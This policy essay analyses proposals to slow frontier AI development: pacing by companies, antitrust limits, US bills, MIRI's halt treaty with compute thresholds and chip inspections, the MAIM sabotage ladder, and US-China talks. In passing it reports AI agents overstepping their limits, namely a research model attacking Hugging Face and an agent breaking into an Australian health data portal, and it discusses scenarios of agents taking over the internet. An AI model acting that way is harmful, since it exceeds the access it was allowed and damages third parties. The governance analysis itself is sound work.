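Companies also need to know that their rivals are complying. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing can last if each firm soon finds out when the other cheats. Without revealing how a company's models work, embedded evaluators could tell everyone whether it had kept its promise. METR is in a good position to do this because it will have worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI.

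But evidence about speed is commercially valuable too, which is why Anthropic removed so much of it from METR's assessment. Rivals would have to trust METR's conclusion without seeing the reasons for it.

American antitrust law makes an explicit agreement risky because it generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, despite the society's argument that the ban protected public safety.

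Six days after Amodei's essay appeared, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman said safety work didn't have to wait for one.

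The subscribers will probably need better evidence than public statements, because a company can say that everyone should slow down without agreeing to do it. But even a weak case could make company lawyers nervous about the talks Amodei wants. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered the business group's question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could clarify which discussions the government considers acceptable, but it wouldn't prevent private lawsuits like this one.

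Sacks responded to the calls for a slowdown by saying that companies are already free to slow down. He is right about the law, which restricts agreements between companies, not a single company's decision to take longer. But the race models explain why a company might want a common limit and still refuse to slow down first.

### Would China catch up?

Amodei's second step covers only companies in democracies, so Chinese developers could continue at full speed. If American companies are six months ahead and slow to half speed, Chinese developers catch up after 12 months. The Americans make six months' worth of progress in that time, so they gain six months for safety work. If they slow to 80% of full speed instead, their lead lasts 30 months, in which they make 24 months' worth of progress and again gain six months.

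More generally, if the lead is L months and the Americans slow to a fraction r of full speed, China catches up after L/(1 − r) months. The time gained is

L/(1 − r) − rL/(1 − r) = L.

American AI companies can't gain more time than their lead over China without losing that lead, however gradually they slow down. To gain the extra year or two that Amodei wants, they would need to be that far ahead already, or China would have to slow down too.

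Amodei wants to lengthen the lead by restricting exports of advanced chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States has other ways to restrain China and has room to take reasonable precautions. The calculation may also be too pessimistic, because Chinese developers learn from American models and might slow down if they had less to learn from. But Amodei's plan needs both export controls and China's participation in the third step, and the controls could make China less willing to join.

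The same concern leads Amodei to reject a complete stop, which he considers infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

### Earlier promises

Several earlier promises by AI companies went further than embedding evaluators. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a promise to pause if it couldn't make its models safe enough.

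Anthropic dropped that promise in the third version of the policy. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as saying that if careful developers paused and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded such commitments were worthless.

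The reasoning is the same as the leader's in Armstrong and colleagues' game, and it may well be correct. It also shows why a promise to slow down unilaterally is likely to fail when keeping it becomes a serious disadvantage. Anthropic has so far kept its smaller promise to give evaluators access, which it can do without losing ground to anyone.

It is harder to tell whether Anthropic itself is slowing down. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed actions that seemed inconsistent with pacing, including $500 billion in deals for computing power and heavy spending on automated research. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and predated his essay. He also listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money, such as delaying its Mythos model. METR found in October that Anthropic's progress was still about twice as fast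 as before, but much of that progress would have come from work begun before September.

Amodei argues for staying at the front because a leading company can pull others towards better practices. Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then take more interest. He admits in a footnote that a company that isn't leading can still influence others this way to some extent. Leading also speeds up everyone else, and his argument suggests that Anthropic could give up some of its lead and keep part of its influence.

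### Proposals in Congress

A law could require every American company to slow down, which would largely solve the antitrust problem because the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with one another. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

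| Proposal | Sponsor or status | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan, revised version | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies, and limits on how fast capabilities grow if the government requires them |

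The SAFE AI Act comes closest to making Amodei's plan compulsory. It would give evaluators the government authority that Karpf considers essential and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. The MONITOR Act could delay releases, but a rule that covers only releases wouldn't have applied to the research model that attacked Hugging Face.

Amodei has proposed five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing. He wants states to be free to go further in most areas and doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. An earlier draft bill from Anthropic that leaked would have overridden a significant amount of state law. Calvin also thought the bill would make it very hard for the government to block a dangerous system. Amodei conceded that the company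 could have handled the matter better.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. Even if Congress passed it in early January 2027, they would not apply until July 2028, ten months after the end of the period in which Amodei fears that agents could take over the internet.

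## Coordination between states: a halt, a slowdown and a threat of sabotage

American AI companies can't gain more time than their lead over China unless China also slows down, and only governments can arrange that. Researchers have proposed a treaty to halt AI development, a treaty to slow it, and threats to sabotage the AI projects of any country that races ahead. All three rely on the difficulty of hiding the huge number of specialised chips needed to train the most capable models.

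### A treaty to stop

In November 2025 MIRI's governance researchers published a draft treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want the United States and China to lead a coalition that grows to include nearly every country. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries paused, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

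The treaty limits how much computation goes into training a model, measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Reviewers see the code and data, American and Chinese inspectors approve the run on site, and developers use only listed techniques |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

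These limits are strict. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using existing models, and the coalition could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do than how much computation goes into it, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

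### What the limits mean in chips and days

Countries would have 120 days to find every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) and place it in a facility that inspectors can visit. Large data centres could stay in place under their present owners. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would rarely affect hobbyists.

The number 16 fits the training limits. At the low precision that AI training can use, an H100 does up to 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. If 16 of them run at half that speed, a run of 10²² FLOP takes

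10²² / (16 × 0.5 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 631,000 seconds,

or 7.3 days. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes a hundred times as long, about two years. The owner of an exempt cluster could therefore dodge the reporting rule within about a week, but would need a lot of patience to reach the banned level.

The same calculation shows what a larger hidden cluster could do. The last column gives Scher and colleagues' judgement of how easy such a cluster would be to find.

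| H100s | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁷ FLOP | Could governments find them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 2,000 years | Exempt |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3.2 years | Probably |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 117 days | Yes |

A country that hid 1,000 chips could break the treaty in 12 days, but the resulting model would be on the scale of those from early 2025. Nobody knows how much training a superintelligence would need. If it needed 10²⁷ FLOP, a secret project would require tens of thousands of chips to finish within a year or so, and the buildings and power consumption of a data centre that size are hard to hide. To find smaller sites, governments would have to rely on sales records, whistleblowers and interviews with the technicians who build data centres.

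Open withdrawal is a bigger problem. A government with 100,000 registered chips could expel the inspectors and complete the 10²⁷ run in four months. Destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them would extend this to a decade or more, but Scher and colleagues think giving up useful AI would be too great a loss. They would let the coalition limit companies' production of new chips, and would respond to a violation with diplomacy, then sanctions, then, if necessary, action to disrupt the project.

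### Checking what the chips are doing

The same chips can train a new model or run an old one, so inspectors would need to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are. They could install cameras, measure power consumption and rerun some of the operator's declared work to check the results. They could also require slow connections between chips. Training, at least with the methods of 2025, needs chips to exchange much more data than running a finished model does, so slow connections would prevent training but still let the chips run finished models. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

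Chips that could be monitored remotely would make all this less intrusive, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms that could withstand a government's attempts to defeat them. They hope engineers could retrofit existing chips in one to two years if the coalition was already tracking them. The treaty would need people on site until remote monitoring was ready.

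New chips are easier to track than old ones. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. But China is building its own supply chain, so the coalition couldn't rely on watching TSMC alone.

### Why the treaty also bans research

Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation. Historically, the amount needed has fallen by a factor of about three each year. If that continued for four years, the two-year run on 16 chips would be 81 times (3⁴) shorter and take nine days.

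Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. They would also ban work on better AI chips and on training methods that spread a run across many small clusters. Research on specific uses such as drug discovery could continue. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research, so governments could interview them, track where they work, and place auditors in former AI companies.

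This is the hardest part of the treaty to enforce. A researcher can have an important idea at home, without using any chips that anyone could count. General methods are also hard to separate from specific ones. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. It came out of work on machine translation, so a regulator in 2017 might easily have approved it as a translation project.

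Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that a treaty limiting only computation leaves research open as the other route to superintelligence, which seems right. But if some research continues despite the ban, the coalition has to keep lowering its thresholds. Its director-general could lower a threshold immediately for 30 days, after which either the United States or China could veto the change.

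The draft treaty lets existing models keep running because, as of August 2025, they didn't seem able to contribute much to building a superintelligence. By October 2026, METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration at Anthropic. A treaty signed now would have to stop people from using existing models for AI research, and inspectors would need to know what those models were being used for as well as whether anyone was training a new one. Scher and colleagues had warned that delay would make these extra controls necessary.

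### Who would control the treaty?

The treaty would give governments detailed knowledge of who owns AI chips and what AI researchers are doing, and two of those governments a veto over the rest of the world's AI. Scher and colleagues accept that officials could abuse these powers. They argue that a race is worse, because a private project that built an obedient superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it.

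That is a good reply to anyone who prefers the race, but a weaker one to anyone who wants a milder treaty. The restrictions are meant to end once alignment researchers have a several-year record of solving problems and broadly agree on methods that would work for superintelligence. Somebody has to judge when that has happened, and the two countries best placed to do so may want to keep their veto.

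Neither government currently wants the treaty, so Scher and colleagues suggest starting with measures that build confidence and make AI projects more visible, then adding restrictions as support grows.

### A slowdown until 2040

*AI 2040: Plan A*, another detailed scenario, is the AI Futures Project's recommendation from July 2026. In it, the American and Chinese governments agree on a verified slowdown that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

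AI keeps improving during those ten extra years, mostly because computing power increases. The plan deliberately holds back improvements in algorithms and requires researchers to make their ideas public.

Slower algorithmic progress would keep chip-tracking useful for longer. At the historical rate, the computation needed to reach a given ability would fall threefold each year, or about 59,000-fold in ten years. If a treaty cut the annual factor from 3 to 1.2, the requirement would fall only about sixfold over the same period. A dangerous project would then still need a large data centre, which other countries could see.

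The drawback is that both countries end up with far more chips. If the world's stock doubled every year for five years and the treaty then collapsed, a training run that would have taken 117 days at the start could take less than four. A halt that also limited chip production would leave more time to respond.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement summarises the case for accepting that risk. The treaty will probably fall apart eventually, so it should slow AI just enough for alignment research to get ahead of AI research in general. If a complete halt collapsed after eight years, alignment researchers would have spent those years studying old models. In a slowdown, they would have worked with increasingly capable models and might have learned much more. But developers would also be closer to superintelligence when the treaty failed, so the argument depends on alignment researchers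 using the time well.

The group's preference is tentative. The scenario includes a longer halt, Plan S, as an alternative, and one of its authors says in the same discussion that this "might even be better than Plan A". An employee of Lightcone, which helped produce the scenario, prefers either Plan S or a version that restricts chips heavily and lets algorithms improve. He thinks that restricting chips would, in many cases, gain 15 to 30 years on its own.

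Another reader wants a delay of decades so that people can find ways to increase human intelligence before anyone builds superintelligence. The author replies that raising intelligence across the population is unlikely within 30 years, and that the world could be worse prepared in some respects by then.

### Should AI research be public or secret?

In the same discussion, a reader raises a sharper objection to requiring researchers to publish their ideas. Someone might find an algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware, and publishing it would give it to everyone in the world at once. The reader wants governments to treat AI research more like nuclear weapons research, with security clearances and criminal penalties for sharing it.

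Another participant objects that if American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories, both governments would know the secret algorithm. Each could then run a superintelligence without the other finding out, and the public wouldn't know there was anything to worry about. The author adds that secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to judge the risks and to check developers' claims that their systems are safe.

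Openness also makes it harder for a small group to gain power through a secret lead, and in Gan's model of the race it removes much of the incentive to go fast. Openness works well as long as progress comes in small steps that still need large data centres. If a single discovery made those data centres unnecessary, keeping it secret would be safer, though perhaps not for long. A treaty might therefore require openness by default and let inspectors from both countries hold back a few exceptional results, but the inspectors would have to recognise such a result before anyone published it.

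### A threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect a voluntary moratorium to fail because armies want the abilities it would forbid, and because countries that can't check on each other will carry on in secret. MIRI's draft, which came eight months later, partly addresses the second problem with inspections.

Hendrycks and colleagues would rely on fear of sabotage to deter states from building superintelligence. They call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed. If a rival builds a superintelligence and loses control of it, everyone is in danger. If the rival keeps control, it may be able to dominate everyone else. Either way, other powerful countries have a reason to stop the project before it succeeds,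 and a government that expects this has less reason to start.

They describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

1. Spies read developers' messages and break into their devices.
2. Saboteurs secretly damage a training run, for example by corrupting its data or making chips fail more often.
3. Hackers openly attack data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Armed forces attack those data centres or power plants physically.
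5. The conflict spreads to many data centres at once, or to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the lower steps will usually be enough, and that this form of deterrence already exists even without a treaty. If so, it hasn't stopped American companies from trying to build superintelligence, a goal they have stated openly for years. China's leaders may not believe that the companies are close, or may not want to be the first to attack.

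### Visible, vulnerable and attacked in time

MAIM works only if rivals can detect a dangerous project. Satellites can easily spot a large data centre, but it is hard to tell from space what the centre is doing. Suppose that one data centre in 100 is secretly training a dangerous model, and that spies correctly flag 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flag 5% of the others. Of 10,000 data centres, they would flag 90 dangerous ones and 495 harmless ones, so about 85% of attacks on flagged sites would hit harmless ones.

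Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of attack would persuade countries to accept them. They suggest that an AI could examine a project's code on site and report only whether it followed the rules, without revealing any secrets. Both sides would have to trust that AI, and each would suspect the other of tampering with it. Solving this problem would also make a treaty easier to verify.

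The threat of sabotage also works only if the project is vulnerable. A country could bury its data centres, but this would take three to five times as long as building them above ground and could cost several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage the site during construction. Spreading a project across many ordinary data centres might protect it better, because destroying them all would take the kind of attack that starts a war. In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, American cyberattacks do little damage to a Chinese complex that is cut off from outside networks. This illustrates why a country might need to escalate further than Hendrycks and colleagues expect.

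The attack also has to come in time, because a finished model can be copied to another building, and destroying the data centre that trained it might then achieve nothing. But attacking early means attacking before there is good evidence of danger. In *AI 2027*, the progression from an AI that codes better than anyone to a superintelligence takes nine months, and the project never suddenly starts to look different from outside during that time. Nuclear deterrence is simpler, since nobody has to guess whether a missile launch is a hostile act. An AI developer could improve its models a little each week without any one week's improvement seeming to justify a war.

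### Misread attacks and escalation

Secret sabotage is the least likely to start a war, but it is also a poor deterrent. Training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, which gives saboteurs cover. A developer that doesn't know it was attacked will fix what looks like a bug and try again. Threats of sabotage might also lead a government to blame a real bug on its rival and retaliate.

An open attack is a clearer warning but far more dangerous. Bombing a power plant that supplies a data centre could also cut off a hospital. The country under attack might think a larger war was beginning, and both countries would have nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to agree in advance on what each step of the escalation ladder means, build large data centres away from cities, and improve their cyberattacks so they need missiles less. They also want to keep AI chips away from terrorists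 and reckless governments, who might not be deterred.

These precautions are sensible, but several need the kind of cooperation that MAIM was supposed to make unnecessary. Hendrycks and colleagues don't want the stand-off to last for decades, and they see it partly as a way to push countries towards verification. MIRI's treaty allows the coalition to disrupt a project that breaks the rules. The two proposals are therefore more similar than they look. But with a treaty, countries would at least have agreed beforehand on what counts as a violation, and an accused country could show inspectors that it was innocent before anyone attacked.

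MAIM's one clear advantage is that a government can start preparing for it without anyone's permission. But its threat of sabotage is more useful for backing an agreement between states than for replacing one.

### When AI needs fewer chips

All of these proposals get weaker as training requires less computation. If the computation needed fell by a factor of three each year, a project that needs 100,000 H100s today would need about 11,000 after two years, 1,200 after four, and 15 after eight, few enough to be exempt under MIRI's treaty. If AI researchers doubled the pace of improvement, so that the computation needed fell by a factor of nine each year, the drop to 15 would take four years.

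MIRI's coalition would then have to inspect ever smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues say that ordinary consumer computers could eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them might be impossible and would be wrong even if it worked. Saboteurs would also find it harder to threaten a million offices than ten enormous data centres. A deal between two governments would matter less, since hundreds of companies and nearly every country can afford half a million dollars' worth of chips.

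This calculation may be too pessimistic. The threefold figure measures how quickly the computation needed to match an existing model's abilities falls, and superintelligence may need far more computation than any model has used so far. Limiting chips should also slow the search for better algorithms, because researchers need large experiments to find out which ideas work. One reader of *AI 2040* estimates that around 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If that is roughly right, a limit on computing power would also achieve much of what a research ban would, while interfering much less with what people can say and study.

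The remaining danger is that someone discovers a method that doesn't depend on scale. Scher and colleagues point out that humans learn from far less data than current models do, so much more efficient methods are clearly possible. Nobody knows how soon someone will find one, and it might come without warning. Governments should therefore treat even a well-run treaty as a way to gain time, and they would gain more by starting while dangerous projects still need enormous data centres.

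### Talks between the United States and China

Diplomacy on AI has begun, but it is far from any of these proposals. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed limits on AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round due in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other (Xinhua, 2026, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

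The incident channel could be valuable in an emergency. In RAND's exercises, officials who faced a rogue AI wanted a line to China already in place. The channel could also stop one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, which is one of the main dangers of MAIM. But the channel depends on each side choosing to report its own failures, and governments can report only what they know. Australia, for instance, didn't learn until September that an OpenAI agent had broken into one of its health data portals in June.

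The American and Chinese governments use different terms for the technology. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American text, which refers to "Super Intelligence", and the Chinese text, which refers to AI. Trump prefers "Super Intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so a channel for "SI incidents" covers ordinary AI. The difference matters little for a hotline, but it would matter a great deal for a treaty that banned only superintelligence.

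Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi said AI should stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Such a rule could reduce the risk of an accidental war, but it would not address a company losing control of a model during training.

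Three days before the meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) reports that China had threatened countermeasures. These controls may preserve the American lead, but they encourage China to make its own chips, which would be harder for outsiders to count. China also has little reason to tell the United States where its chips are while the United States is trying to reduce their number. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind, so there may still be time to trade looser controls for inspections.

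### The Manchester Compact

Britain is trying to bring in more countries. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which he wants the G20 to agree to during Britain's presidency in 2027. The G20 is a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. He said that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months" (CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)).

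*We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four principles. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it. Britain will pursue this international agreement before it passes its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

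Independent checks are the most promising of the four, because they could grow into the inspections that a treaty would need. The compact currently sets no limit on training and has no provision for counting chips. The G20 also works by consensus, so Trump, who opposes global regulation, could block the compact or keep it very vague.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed standards before then. Exchanging lists of their largest data centres would be a useful next step for the United States and China. Neither country would have to give up any chips or slow model development, and each could check much of the other's list by satellite.
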